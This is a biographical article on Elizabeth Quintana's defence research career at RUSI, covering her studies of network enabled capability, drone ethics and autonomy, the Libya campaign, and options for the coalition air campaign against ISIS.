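# Elizabeth Quintana: her career in defence research at RUSI and after

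## Engineering education and first posts at RUSI

Elizabeth Quintana trained as an engineer and became a defence analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. She worked there on military communications, defence procurement, air power and new technology. She later ran its Military Sciences team, and RUSI now lists her as an Associate Fellow, an outside expert affiliated with the institute.

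The Duke of Wellington prompted the founding of RUSI in 1831, initially to study naval and military science. RUSI still described doctrine and procurement as central to its work in the front of Tipping's *Key Issues Affecting the Provision of Logistics Support*, a RUSI paper on supplying British forces abroad. Its Military Sciences group studies armed forces, their equipment and their operations. The staff on the group's *Military Sciences* page include specialists in air power, in acquisition (the process by which a defence ministry chooses, buys and supports equipment) and in C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the systems by which forces gather and share information. Quintana's early posts were in acquisition and C4ISR.

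### Degrees and robotics research

Almost everything on record about her career before RUSI comes from one of its staff biographies, *Elizabeth Quintana*, which has four short paragraphs and includes only one year, 2001.

Quintana earned an MEng in Automatic Control and Systems Engineering from the University of Sheffield, then an MSc in Aerospace Engineering from Texas A&M University. The years of both degrees are unknown. In automatic control, a sensor measures what a machine is doing, a controller compares the measurement with what the machine should be doing, and a motor or valve corrects the difference. An autopilot holds an aircraft at a set height this way, and much of the technology of unmanned vehicles relies on the same principle.

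She took a graduate assistantship at Texas A&M in 2001, according to RUSI, and spent two years on a collaborative robotics project for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense and, having no laboratories of its own, works through universities and companies. She probably studied for her MSc during the same two years, since graduate assistants are normally students on a degree course.

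"Collaborative robotics" had two meanings at the time. Engineers used it for teams of robots that divide a job among themselves, such as small vehicles that search a building and combine their findings into one map. They also used it for a machine that shares a task with a human worker, such as an arm that steadies a heavy part while a person guides it into place. The first meaning is more likely here because the military funded the work. RUSI does not name the project or the laboratory, so Quintana's part in the work is unknown.

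She also spent two years running technical conferences for the international defence community. Her employer and the years are unknown.

### When she joined

RUSI does not say when she joined, and any estimate depends on whether her conference work came before or after her time in Texas. If it came after, her assistantship ended in about 2003 and the conference work in about 2005, and she is unlikely to have joined RUSI before then. If it came before, she could have joined from about 2003.

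The order of two sentences in the biography is weak evidence for the later date. The biography lists her RUSI posts starting with the most recent. The next paragraph mentions the conferences before Texas, so if it follows the same order, the conferences were her last job before RUSI. Both periods of "two years" are also round figures, and there may have been gaps between jobs.

The latest date Quintana could have joined RUSI is more certain than the earliest. She signed *Is NEC Dead?* as Head of Military Information Studies in RUSI's Military Sciences Department, and in it she referred in the past tense to a RUSI conference of 17 and 18 October 2007. An undated RUSI notice, *New Research Project Investigating the Status of the UK's Network Enabled Capability*, listed her as the contact for the same study, with a report due in September, before the conference, so the notice probably dates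 from the summer of 2007 or a little earlier. She therefore joined between 2003 and 2007, more likely in the second half of that period.

### Networks and procurement

RUSI lists Quintana's earlier posts as including head of the C4ISR programme and head of the acquisition programme, but gives no dates for either. If the list runs from latest to earliest, she led C4ISR first, then acquisition, and then became a senior fellow in air power and technology. It is not known whether the first two posts overlapped.

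C4ISR covers radios, computer networks, the cameras and radars that collect information, and the people who interpret it. Acquisition runs from deciding what a force needs, through contracts and upgrades, to disposal. The two fields constantly overlap because information technology becomes outdated much faster than a defence ministry buys it. According to RUSI's *C4ISR and Emerging Tech* page, the programme's research now centres on how AI and autonomous systems affect military decision-making. It still covers procurement and the dealings between large and small defence firms, which were Quintana's subjects in 2007.

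Quintana's earliest datable publication, *Is NEC Dead?*, belongs to both fields. Network Enabled Capability (NEC) was the Ministry of Defence's programme for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons so that each could use information from the others. In *Challenges for the UK network enabled capability programme*, Wing Commander Wray traced it to Network Centric Warfare and thought Britain was right to pursue it, though the risk was high. By 2007 the case for NEC had weakened. The defence budget was shrinking, and British forces were fighting insurgents, a kind of war in which influence perhaps counted for more than tactical superiority, as RUSI said when it announced the study. Yet troops in the field kept asking for better communications.

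Judging by the foreword, officials had told Quintana's institute that they were surprised by rumours from industry that the NEC programme was dead. Quintana set out to test the rumours. She collected views from prime contractors (the firms that hold the main contracts), subcontractors, small companies, consultants and academics, and presented them without attribution. The vast majority said that NEC was not dead, but they had much to say about its condition.

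Most contributors thought the ministry was badly organised for the job. It had no senior chief information officer, and the general responsible for NEC also had to look after the rest of the equipment programme. The army, navy and air force each put their own platforms first, which the contributors thought was clearest in the piecemeal buying of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). Money for Reaper, one such aircraft, had already come out of Dabinett, the programme meant to manage and share the intelligence UAVs collect, and Britain was buying UAVs faster than the means to use that intelligence.

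The section on acquisition is mainly about urgent operational requirements, purchases that bypass the slow normal process to meet the needs of a current war. One contributor described more than £20 million of communications and computing equipment that went straight into the field for the first phase of the Iraq operation. It made a real difference, but the troops had no time to train on it and, by the contributor's estimate, used only 25 to 35 per cent of what it could do. Such purchases also left costs to be met once the operations ended, then approaching £600 million for information systems alone. Quintana's contributors wanted to keep the method and speed up ordinary procurement in the same way, with early prototypes and a readiness to discard equipment after five years instead of planning for 25 or 30.

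There was also a shortage of people. Industry estimated that the ministry and the intelligence services were 400 image analysts short, and warned that without action in the next twelve months, five years of imagery would go unprocessed. Officers on the command staff courses now had two weeks of science, down from three months.

It is unclear how far to trust this evidence, because Quintana gave proportions ("a large majority", "just over half") but no head count, and many of her contributors sold the equipment under discussion. Their calls for firmer contracts and more trust in industry's experts are unsurprising. Some of the testimony is more persuasive because it goes against the sellers' interests. When asked whether there was enough money for NEC, most contributors said yes, provided that the ministry managed the programme carefully. Those who called NEC dead blamed too much attention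 to equipment and too little to people, training and doctrine.

In a footnote that points towards her next subject, she noted that some readers confused connecting weapons to a network with letting them fire automatically. She saw a reason for automatic fire only at sea, where a ship may have seconds to defend itself. In a city, three people driving erratically with equipment in the car might be terrorists or a television crew, so for the foreseeable future a human would always be "in the loop" to make the decision.

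### The 2008 paper on unmanned vehicles

Within months RUSI held a meeting on whether that would remain true. RUSI's web page for the resulting paper, *The Ethics and Legal Implications of Unmanned Vehicles*, records a one-day event on 27 February but omits the year, which was almost certainly 2008. *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, a press report reposted by CounterVortex, mentions a Pentagon plan of December 2007 and describes the roboticist Noel Sharkey as about to speak at a one-day London conference on a Wednesday, the day on which 27 February fell in 2008.

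The speakers covered the state of military robotics, the British and international law that might apply to it, and the loopholes in that law. Participants then debated in round tables who is responsible when an unmanned system kills someone, how such systems affect friendly forces, enemies and civilians, and when an autonomous system might be the more ethical choice. RUSI did not object to robots for surveillance or bomb disposal, which spare soldiers tedium and danger. It worried about armed UAVs hunting suspected terrorists, armed robots clearing houses and automated weapons guarding borders. It noted that the US Army planned to automate about 30 per cent of its ground vehicles by 2015, but added that recent counter-insurgency campaigns had shown that a technological lead is useful but does not guarantee success.

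Sharkey, of Sheffield University, where Quintana had taken her MEng, feared that governments were rushing into machines that kill without human control before anyone had thought through the law or the morality. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued nearly the opposite. The British Computer Society (BCS), the professional body that had helped to start the debate, describes his talk in *Guns don't kill people, robots do*. Arkin began with how soldiers behave. By the BCS's figures, fewer than half thought that non-combatants should be treated with respect, and more than a third would accept torture to save a comrade. A robot has no right of self-defence, so it can hold its fire and accept a risk that a person would not. Arkin proposed to add an "ethical governor", software that would check every intended action against rules of engagement drawn from international law. His case depends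 on whether such software can be built. Arkin was trying to build it, and he conceded that parts of his case were unproven.

*Ethics and Legal Implications of Military Unmanned Vehicles* appears to be the full report that BCS expected RUSI to write on the February 2008 conference. The evidence for its author and date comes from a blogger's July 2011 review of the same title, which names the author as Quintana, "Head of Military Technology & Information Studies". The reviewer found no date in the document, only references to the conference, and noticed that RUSI's website dated the paper to 27 January 2008, a month before the event. That date must be a mistake, and the paper came out after 27 February 2008, probably in the same year.

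The job title is also puzzling because it does not appear in RUSI's biography of her. It closely resembles "Head of Military Information Studies", her title in late 2007, and the simplest reading is that she held one post, which gained responsibility for technology between the two bylines. That post may be the one RUSI now calls Programme Head C4ISR, since C4ISR was the subject of the 2007 paper. No source confirms either inference, and the two bylines are the only evidence for the approximate dates of her early titles.

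RUSI had issued the paper as an Occasional Paper, its label for research papers, but the reviewer found it mostly a compilation of presentations from the conference, with many gaps in its account of how unmanned vehicles had developed. The reviewer called it "slightly dishonest" to present the paper as more than that, and saw this as a symptom of institutes that prize quantity over quality. The pages on ethics seemed generic and speculative to the reviewer, who doubted that the paper's writers had talked much with the people who operate the machines. In the reviewer's experience, operators argued about these questions often and vigorously. The review proposed discussing, among other things, whether a drone strike across a border differs from the same strike by a piloted aircraft, and whether a drone pilot in the United States remains a lawful target on the drive home.

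Some of this criticism is fair. RUSI described the conference as the foundation of the report, so the material was bound to be second-hand, and *Is NEC Dead?* had also been a collection of other people's views. But in 2007 Quintana had said plainly that she was collecting views, so readers could judge the result accordingly. The complaint that the BCS, a body with little standing in the field, had really produced the paper is weaker. The BCS writer left the report to RUSI, and outside backing was not unusual in the series. IBM, for example, sponsored Tipping's paper on logistics.

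A compilation also has some merit in this case. The BCS writer left the event with the impression that experts from the different sides of the subject had never before met to discuss it in any detail. As the reviewer says, operators may well have been arguing among themselves, but without lawyers or roboticists in the room. Despite the review's critical opening, the reviewer credits the paper with remembering ground and sea vehicles when aircraft got 90 per cent of the coverage, and blames the stale information more on the speed of change in the field than on the author. Three years on, the reviewer still thought the paper useful as a "firestarter" for professional discussion.

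## Research on air power and drones

RUSI lists Quintana's last post before she ran its Military Sciences team as Senior Research Fellow for Air Power and Technology. Air power is the military use of aircraft and related systems. Her known work on the subject includes a 2011 commentary on drones, a chapter in a report on the Libya campaign, two papers on how allied forces could work together, and a 2014 commentary on air strikes against ISIS, the jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria.

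### Dates of the post

RUSI gives no dates for Quintana's air power post, and none of her known bylines uses the title, so its start and end dates have to be inferred from her other jobs. She still had her earlier title in the 2008 paper on unmanned vehicles and apparently ran the acquisition programme next, so she probably took up the air power post in 2009 or later.

Quintana became RUSI's Director of Military Sciences in 2013 or in the first eight months of 2014. Michael Codner had held the post until 2013, and Quintana already had the title in *Europe's Air Transport and Air-to-Air Refuelling Capability*, a paper she wrote with Codner and another RUSI colleague, Henrik Heidenkamp. They wanted to prompt debate before a NATO summit in September, which must be the Wales summit of 2014.

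As director she still ran the Air Power and Technology programme, so she may have kept the older title for a time. By 26 April 2017 her title was senior research fellow for futures and technology, according to the Telegraph's *Military seeks Amazon-style delivery drones to resupply troops on the front line* (2017). She told the newspaper that cargo drones would be "slightly less controversial than using armed drones" and that armed forces were looking to private companies for ideas. Justin Bronk now holds the air power post, according to RUSI's *Justin Bronk*.

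### The 2011 commentary on drones

On 30 March 2011 the Ministry of Defence published *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a doctrine note on military drones. Newspapers covered it in mid-April under headlines about Terminators. In her commentary *Unmanned Systems*, Quintana welcomed the note but thought the headlines outlandish. The commentary is undated, but she probably wrote it that spring, since she cited press stories of 17 and 18 April and described the Libya campaign, which ended that October, as still under way.

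Quintana began by conceding to the critics that UAVs "lower the bar to war". A government that sends a pilot across a border risks seeing that pilot killed or paraded before the world's press. It runs no such risk with an unmanned aircraft or a cruise missile, and Quintana put the two in the same class. She wanted policy measures to guard against the temptation but did not name any.

She argued that the larger UAVs were still too vulnerable to use at the start of a war. Over Libya, Predators flew only after the threat from the country's air defences had gone. None of the larger UAVs carried equipment to protect it from missiles, because the designers had meant UAVs to be disposable, yet many cost around £30 million each. The ministry forecast in its doctrine note that complex unmanned aircraft would soon cost about as much as manned ones, according to a briefing paper republished by UAS Vision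 (2013), a news site on unmanned aircraft.

Her argument holds for a country with working air defences, but much of the controversy was about other places. Aaronson and Johnson (2013) pointed out in *Hitting the Target?*, a later RUSI report without a chapter by Quintana, that the United States was using drones to kill individuals in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, where it was not actively engaged in armed conflict. Drones can make such strikes politically easy even if they could not survive a missile attack. In polling for the same report, nearly half of the British public said that drones made it too easy for Western governments to take military action abroad, although a majority also thought that they helped to reduce casualties. This shows that Quintana's first point was a common worry, though not that drones have led any government into a war. Her reply about air defences answers only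 part of that worry.

Quintana based most of her case for drones on a comparison between how cockpit pilots and remote pilots decide whether to fire. The cockpit pilot had a small screen and little information beyond the target's co-ordinates, and had to fly a high-performance aircraft at the same time. The remote pilot could concentrate on the task for up to eight hours, with a larger screen that sometimes allowed individuals to be recognised. An image analyst who knew the local customs and the latest intelligence was on hand, and headquarters could supply more. Since the aircraft could stay over an area for up to twenty hours, the crew often had time to follow an insurgent home and leave the arrest to police or ground troops. Quintana thought this especially useful against insurgencies, whose members may have joined under coercion. Remote crews also served tours of about three years instead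 of three months, and could store their imagery in case anyone questioned a strike.

From this she concluded that remotely piloted aircraft might be the more ethical choice. She gave no sources for the figures, and her only note cites the newspaper stories about Terminators. Much of the advantage also comes from better information, which can help the pilot of a manned aircraft too. Quintana's own Libyan example suggests this, since she reported great reluctance there to drop weapons without live imagery of the ground. This is a reason to watch a target before any strike, whether the aircraft is manned or remotely piloted.

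Such watching takes a lot of people. According to the briefing on UAS Vision, Air Vice-Marshal Jon Lamonte told a RUSI air power conference in October 2009 that 39 Squadron, which flew Reapers from Nevada, had more people per aircraft than a traditional fast-jet squadron. The expert support that Quintana described existed, but Britain had been short of image analysts since at least 2007 and would have struggled to extend it to many more aircraft.

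The House of Commons Defence Committee later came to a similar view of the crews, finding that they felt a strong connection to their life-and-death decisions despite the distance. It had announced its inquiry into remotely piloted aircraft in July 2013, in *Remote Control* (2013), and it published a volume of additional written evidence, *Remote Control* (2014), on 25 March 2014. The committee was satisfied that a robust system reviewed every weapon release from British remotely piloted aircraft, though it recognised that the public and some organisations wanted the ministry to disclose more. It is not known whether Quintana gave evidence.

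Quintana considered full autonomy the harder problem, meaning aircraft that pick their own targets and attack with little or no human intervention. Some weapons could already seek out one type of target, such as a radar or a tank, but an autonomous aircraft might attack many types, perhaps including people. She saw little or no interest in this in the armed forces, because a malfunction would be a strategic disaster. They preferred to move gradually from man-in-the-loop, where a person makes each decision to fire, to man-on-the-loop.

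Quintana described man-on-the-loop as an arrangement in which the machine handles some of the information but a human still makes the final decision, so no weapon fires without a person's consent. The term usually means that a person supervises the machine and can intervene, which allows a weapon to fire unless someone stops it. By 2011 she was reporting a gradual move away from the human control she had expected in 2007, and her definition makes that move look smaller than it was.

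She also doubted the value of a human decision if the person saw only the machine's answer. She wrote that most people would not question the answer without information on how the machine had reached it. She cited a case in which a US Patriot air-defence system mistook an RAF Tornado for a missile and its operator then shot the aircraft down. Quintana placed this in Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, but it happened in March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war.

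The wrong date does not affect her argument. A bigger weakness is that a Patriot crew has very little time to check a suspected missile, whereas she had just said that drone crews had hours. She had drawn that distinction herself in 2007, when she made an exception for ships under attack. The Patriot case is therefore a better warning about automated defences than about the drones of 2011, although it would apply to a drone that had to react as quickly. Alex Leveringhaus and Tjerk de Greef, who wrote about a related problem in the volume edited by Aaronson and Johnson, wanted designers to give remote operators better information without making them less accountable.

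Quintana ended by discussing policy. She said that even a well-trained person can act immorally, and one of her main concerns about drones in Pakistan was the CIA's lack of transparency. In her view, any intervention would eventually need a political settlement, so the difficulty was knowing when to use force. Aaronson and Johnson agreed two years later that how drones were used needed more scrutiny than the technology. That argument is persuasive for a Reaper operated by a crew but less so for autonomous weapons, because a machine's design determines how much its operator can see and question.

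### Libya and allied air power

Quintana drew several of her examples in 2011 from the Libya campaign, and she returned to it in her later work on air power. NATO and its partners spent seven months bombing Muammar Qadhafi's forces in Operation Unified Protector. They flew 26,320 sorties, roughly 120 a day, according to Sebastian Ritchie in the RAF's *Air Power Review*. British aircraft flew about 3,000 of them, including 2,100 strike sorties against 640 targets.

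Quintana was one of nine contributors to *Short War, Long Shadow*, RUSI's main report on the 2011 Libya campaign. In it, Clarke, Cameron and colleagues judged the operation a resounding military success but expected it to become a "strategic footnote" rather than a model for later interventions, because the political circumstances were so unusual. DefenceTalk published RUSI's summary on 21 March 2012 in *The Political and Military Legacies of the 2011 Libya Campaign*, so the report dates from that month or shortly before. RUSI had already issued an interim report, *Accidental Heroes*, but credited it only to "a range of RUSI analysts", and her part in it is unknown.

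Her 2014 paper with Heidenkamp and Codner examined Europe's reliance on the United States for tankers, the aircraft that refuel fighters in flight on long missions. Libya had exposed this weakness. The United States had about 90 per cent of the refuelling capability on which Europe relied. European countries planned to have around 100 tankers by 2025, which Quintana and her co-authors put at less than 40 per cent of what NATO required, implying a requirement of more than 250.

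They suggested extending existing schemes through which European countries shared transport aircraft. Governments had started these between 2006 and 2010, largely to supply the NATO force in Afghanistan, and the withdrawal from that country left room for other uses. Sharing works best when one country's aircraft are idle while another's are busy, but the paper was about a crisis, and in a joint war every member would want the tankers at once. A common command could still send them where they were most useful, but it could not make up for a shortage of that size. The three accepted that Europe would not be able to operate entirely alone.

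The other paper, *Cross-Domain Operations and Interoperability*, came from the second of two workshops that RUSI held with the RAF, and Quintana is its only named author. It has no date, but she called the US Joint Operational Access Concept "recent", and the Pentagon released that in January 2012, so she probably wrote the paper in 2012 or 2013. The concept was a plan for fighting an enemy who uses long-range missiles and similar weapons to keep foreign forces out of a region, or to restrict their movements once inside. It proposed networking US forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace so that those in one domain could open the way for those in another.

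Quintana saw a risk that a smaller country would overstretch itself by trying to do all of this on a limited budget. She also saw a chance to get more out of existing forces through closer integration with neighbours. The idea resembles Network Enabled Capability with allied forces added to the network. Judging by her 2007 study, Britain had trouble connecting its own three services, so integration with several other countries was likely to be harder.

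### Air strikes against ISIS

In September 2014 Quintana, already director of Military Sciences, wrote *British Air Strikes Options in the Middle East* for RUSI as Britain prepared to join the campaign against ISIS. It applied the experience of Libya to a decision that the British government was about to make. The piece is undated, but she wrote it in the same week as air strikes by the United States and five Arab partners, whose first strikes in Syria were on 23 September 2014.

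Arab countries had also taken part in the Libya campaign, and their advice had strongly influenced NATO's commanders. Quintana therefore asked whether Western countries should send combat aircraft or leave the bombing to regional partners and provide only support.

She started with the size of the task. More than 200 combat aircraft had not been enough to cover all of Libya at once, and operations had shifted between the west and the east. She wrote that ISIS had spread over an area almost as large as Libya. This cannot be right as a measure of land, because Libya covers about 1.76 million square kilometres and Iraq and Syria together only about 620,000. The comparison makes more sense if she meant the populated coastal strip where most of the Libyan fighting took place. Her broader point, that a few dozen aircraft could not watch every front, does not depend on the comparison.

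The Pentagon estimated that the campaign might last for years, and few air forces could sustain operations for that long. Qatar had twelve combat aircraft. Turkey had decided to stay out, other European countries might send a handful of aircraft each, and Iranian aircraft would probably need separate airspace to avoid accidents. Britain had eight combat aircraft in Afghanistan, and Quintana thought it unlikely to sustain more than that in Iraq over several years, especially as the RAF was reducing its Tornado force.

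She based this estimate on an existing deployment and gave no calculation of crews, maintenance or spare aircraft. The estimate was about right for the first year, when Britain kept eight Tornados in Cyprus for the campaign. In December 2015 the government doubled the force by sending two more Tornados and six Typhoons, so the limit depended partly on how much priority ministers gave to the war.

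Britain had so few combat aircraft to offer that it could do more in other ways. A shortage of surveillance aircraft and tankers had severely hampered the bombing of Libya, and Quintana thought intelligence, from the air and the ground, was now the greatest need. Targets were likely to appear only briefly. Britain had already committed Rivet Joint, an aircraft that intercepts signals, and its allies also valued the Sentinel and Shadow surveillance aircraft. It could also send Reaper drones, but might have to negotiate a base in Iraq so that they did not waste hours in transit.

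Air strikes also tend to work best with people on the ground who can find a target and mark it with a laser. Special forces could do this and train Kurdish and other local troops. Britain could supply headquarters staff too. It had sent nearly 900 people to the Libya operation, many to the centres that planned and controlled the flights, and it already had personnel at the American air operations centre in Qatar.

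The supply of weapons was another constraint. Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile had done well in Libya because it caused little damage around its target, but European stockpiles had shrunk so much that the United States had to supply many of the countries flying F-16s. The Arab partners flew mostly American aircraft and would draw on the same American stocks, which budget cuts had reduced. Quintana thought this might slow the campaign.

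She concluded that Britain's most useful contribution would arguably be intelligence assets, special forces and analysts. This conclusion is in some tension with her worry that the Arab air forces were too small to keep up the strikes without help. The two views are consistent if the United States could fill the gap in bombers, since eight British aircraft would then add little, while good surveillance aircraft and trained analysts were scarce everywhere. She gave less support for including special forces, remarking only that British troops had excelled at such work in the past.

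She expected the government to go beyond this kind of help. She wrote that officials would want to show solidarity with the United States, and that this would "inevitably mean airstrikes". The House of Commons approved strikes in Iraq on 26 September, and RAF Tornados hit their first targets four days later.

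## Directing Military Sciences, editorial work and later positions

Quintana was already running the Military Sciences group when she wrote about British air strikes in September 2014, and she ran it for at least another year. In 2015 she and Jonathan Eyal, RUSI's international director, edited two Occasional Papers on the war against ISIS, both titled *Inherently Unresolved*. The first (Eyal and Quintana, 2015) came out in September and covers the politics of the region, and the second (Quintana and Eyal, 2015) came out in October and covers the military operation. She later moved to a post in futures and technology, and then became an Associate Fellow.

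### The directorship

Quintana's title in the September paper is "Director of RUSI's Military Sciences group", and the wording in the October paper is almost the same. She was responsible for defence management and for operational analysis, which uses data and models to compare ways of fighting or equipping a force. She also led RUSI's work on defence questions ahead of the Strategic Defence and Security Review, which the government published that November.

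Her predecessor was probably Michael Codner, a former naval officer. According to RUSI's *Michael Codner*, he stepped down in 2013, stayed on as a senior research fellow and retired in April 2021. RUSI does not name his successor, but Quintana had the title by the summer of 2014, which leaves little time for anyone in between.

A caption in the RUSI video *RAF Tornado planes over Iraq* seems to conflict with these dates, because it still gives Quintana's title as Senior Research Fellow on Air Power and Technology. The video is undated, but it is about the decision to keep Tornados in service until at least March 2017, which the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, announced on a visit to Iraq in August 2015. Quintana had become director about a year earlier. Either she kept the older title for her work on aircraft, or the caption writer used an old description.

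Quintana was certainly still director as late as October 2015. By April 2017 the Telegraph was calling her a senior research fellow for futures and technology, so she probably gave up the directorship in the eighteen months between.

Peter Roberts may have taken over from her directly. He was director by 17 March 2021, when he discussed the government's new defence review in a RUSI video, *Initial Military Assessment* (2021). The University of Exeter's *Dr Peter Roberts* mentions the directorship but gives no dates. The current director, Matthew Savill, came later. According to RUSI's *Matthew Savill*, he joined the Ministry of Defence in 2003 and spent more than twenty years as a civil servant, so he is unlikely to have joined RUSI before about 2023.

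### The paper on regional politics

By September 2015 an American-led coalition had been bombing ISIS for a year. Eyal and Quintana thought the campaign had become mired in the region's other conflicts. In a joint note at the front of the paper, they wrote that American-backed Kurdish forces deserved much of the credit for pushing ISIS back, but that Turkey would not tolerate any more Kurdish-held territory. Helping one group could upset the balance among the others. The editors feared that the campaign could grow into a much deeper conflict and that only ISIS would really benefit. They wanted the United States, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia to move past their deadlock over the future of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and seek a settlement that did not favour one sect.

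Michael Stephens wrote the chapters on the emergence of ISIS and on the Gulf states, Gareth Stansfield the one on Iraq, Ali Ansari the one on Iran and Igor Sutyagin the one on Russia. Sutyagin did not think Russia had decided to confront ISIS directly, because the troops it had just sent to Syria were in areas where ISIS was not present and were supporting Assad against groups that were fighting ISIS.

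The two editors seem to have differed about borders. In their joint note, they treated the break-up of the region's states as a danger. In his introduction, Eyal advised Western governments to accept that some Arab states would not survive within their existing borders. He cited the Balkan wars of the 1990s to argue that holding a failed state together can cause more bloodshed than letting it split. Quintana was more cautious in October, when she warned that extensive support for Kurdish or Shia militias could fatally undermine Iraq's territorial integrity. Iraq's Kurdish region voted for independence in September 2017. Within weeks, the Iraqi government sent troops into the disputed city of Kirkuk, and the region stayed part of Iraq.

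### Buying time

For the October paper, Justin Bronk wrote about the air campaign and Peter Quentin about land forces. Ewan Lawson, a former RAF officer, covered the effort to counter ISIS propaganda, called the "battle of the narrative". Raffaello Pantucci covered the terrorist threat to Britain. Quintana wrote the introduction, subtitled "A Military Operation to Buy Time".

President Obama had promised in September 2014 to "degrade and ultimately destroy" ISIS. His strategy had nine lines of effort, among them humanitarian aid, better government in Iraq and action against the group's finances. The main military task was to deny ISIS a safe haven. In Quintana's account, air strikes and local troops were meant to hold ISIS back while the political work took effect. But that work had largely failed in Iraq, and in Syria the West had no credible partner to begin it with.

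Other governments were making a settlement harder. Russia and Iran both supported Assad, and on 30 September 2015 Russia began its own air strikes, which a Kremlin spokesman admitted were also aimed at Assad's other opponents. Russia had also sent air-defence systems, although ISIS had almost no air power. Quintana surmised that they were meant to deter the coalition from trying to remove Assad. Some coalition members had also turned to other enemies. Saudi Arabia was concentrating on Yemen, and Turkey was bombing the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a Kurdish militant group, under cover of strikes against ISIS.

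The bombing had done a lot of damage but had not won the war. According to American figures cited by Bronk, coalition aircraft had damaged or destroyed 10,684 targets by 7 August 2015, including 119 tanks and 340 Humvees. Yet the Iraqi city of Ramadi had fallen to ISIS in May. Iraqi and Kurdish troops consistently said that the strikes were vital but too few, and took too long to call in. In September General Martin Dempsey, the most senior American officer, had described the campaign as "tactically stalemated".

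Quintana concluded that only ground forces could destroy ISIS as a military power, and she could not see where enough of them would come from. The Iraqi army had collapsed in 2014 partly because its soldiers lacked the will to fight, which training alone could not fix. The Kurds were stretched, and taking more ground risked angering both Turkey and the local Arabs. Western governments did not want to send combat troops, and Quintana thought they had good reasons. Iraq's foreign minister had rejected the idea, most Iraqis would probably have disliked it, and a Western army would have fitted the apocalyptic story that ISIS told its followers. It might also have had to operate alongside Shia militias, which raised ethical problems.

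Dempsey expected the training of local forces to take up to twenty years. Quintana thought the greatest difficulty over such a period would be holding together a coalition of more than sixty members. She suggested that open-ended containment might be more realistic. The coalition would keep weakening ISIS and limit its spread, without expecting to destroy it, until the Syrian civil war ended. It could consider this a success if ISIS became weak enough for the region and the West to tolerate. Quintana did not find this approach appealing, but she thought the coalition might adopt it by default.

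Containment depended on one of two hopes. The first was that ISIS would collapse from within, as its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had done when Sunni tribes turned against it in the Awakening movement. This was not a close precedent, because the tribes had fought alongside well over 100,000 American troops, and Quintana had just explained why Western troops should not return. Containment also needed time, as the existing strategy did, and by her own account time had made the war more complicated.

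The second hope was that a change in the regional balance would produce ground forces strong enough to destroy ISIS. This happened sooner than she seems to have expected. In October 2015, the month of the paper, Kurdish and Arab fighters in Syria formed the Syrian Democratic Forces, which took Raqqa, the ISIS capital, two years later with American air support. Iraqi forces had retaken Mosul in July 2017. ISIS lost its last village in Syria in March 2019, while the civil war was still going on, so the coalition had destroyed it as a territorial power without waiting for a political settlement. Quintana was right that this would take local ground troops, but too pessimistic about finding them. She was more accurate about the politics, since ISIS survived as an insurgency in both countries.

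### Seven options for Britain

Quintana did not think Britain, as a junior partner, could change the coalition's strategy. Britain was already the second-largest contributor to the air campaign, with eight Tornados, ten Reapers and several surveillance, command and tanker aircraft. It also had 275 people on the ground in Iraq. She suggested seven ways Britain could do more.

The most contentious was to extend RAF strikes from Iraq to Syria. Quintana thought the existing limit made little operational sense, because ISIS power was centred around Raqqa and Dayr az-Zawr, both in Syria. The obstacle was legal and political, since Iraq had asked for British help but operations over Syria had a weaker basis in law. Despite the limit, the government had authorised a drone strike on a British member of ISIS in Syria that August, its first targeted strike against one of its own citizens. Quintana called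 the strike highly controversial but did not discuss it further. The strike was an example of the risk she had conceded in 2011, that drones make it easier for a government to use force across a border.

She admitted that British aircraft would add little to the coalition's striking power over Syria, but said they would show the government's determination and give the coalition's air commander more options. Her case for extending the strikes to Syria was therefore mostly political. In 2014 she had expected officials to have a similar motive, the wish to show solidarity with the United States. Parliament approved strikes in Syria on 2 December 2015.

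She had a better military argument for more training against improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or homemade bombs. Britain had a decade of experience with them in Iraq and Afghanistan and already led the coalition's work against them. Vehicle bombs had been central to ISIS's successes in 2015, so training Iraqi troops to deal with them would make large ISIS attacks much harder to mount. Quintana also proposed long-term mentoring of Iraqi brigades and a bigger British role in the general training programme. She conceded that the programme lacked Iraqi trainees rather than trainers, so more British instructors would not have helped much unless Iraq sent more recruits.

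She thought intelligence was still Britain's greatest practical contribution, and she wanted more of it. It was also useful at home. The security services had foiled six terrorist plots in the year to September 2015, and about 700 British citizens were thought to have gone to the Middle East to fight. She suggested that Britain also take the lead on financial intelligence, working with the City of London to trace foreign fighters through their money and restrict ISIS's funds.

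Pantucci's chapter supports this emphasis on work other than bombing. He noted that American drone strikes in Pakistan had substantially weakened al-Qaeda without eliminating it. He also thought British law focused too heavily on detention and prevention, and he wanted more thought given to returning fighters who posed no threat.

The other two options were diplomatic and humanitarian. Britain could give more support to the peace process led by the UN envoy Staffan de Mistura, although disagreement over Assad's future was blocking serious talks. It could also press the coalition, the European Union and the UN to plan for refugees. She expected people to keep leaving for Europe long after any peace agreement, because many would go once they had the means.

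She did not cost or rank the seven options, so it is hard to tell which she would have chosen on a limited budget, particularly as several would have needed intelligence analysts at the same time.

### RUSI periodicals

There is no evidence that Quintana edited a RUSI periodical. Quintana and Eyal's notes on contributors to the October paper list Eyal as editor of *RUSI Newsbrief* and Bronk as assistant editor of *RUSI Defence Systems*, an online journal. They list no such role for Quintana, so she probably had none at the time, though she could have edited either publication earlier or later.

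It is not clear who edited *RUSI Defence Systems* when Bronk, who has since become its editor, was the assistant. The Org's *Michael Codner*, a page on a website of company staff lists, describes Codner as the journal's editorial director. The page is a weak source because it still lists him as working at RUSI, from which he retired in 2021, and gives no separate dates for the editorial job.

### Futures and technology

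Quintana next studied how new technology affects defence, security and society. RUSI lists her interests as space, unmanned technology and robotics, 3D and 4D printing, and artificial intelligence and analytics. Her interest in space included "New Space", the private companies that have made rockets and satellites cheaper. 4D printing produces objects that change shape over time, for example when they get warm or wet. She connected these technologies with questions about social media, global communications and the future of work.

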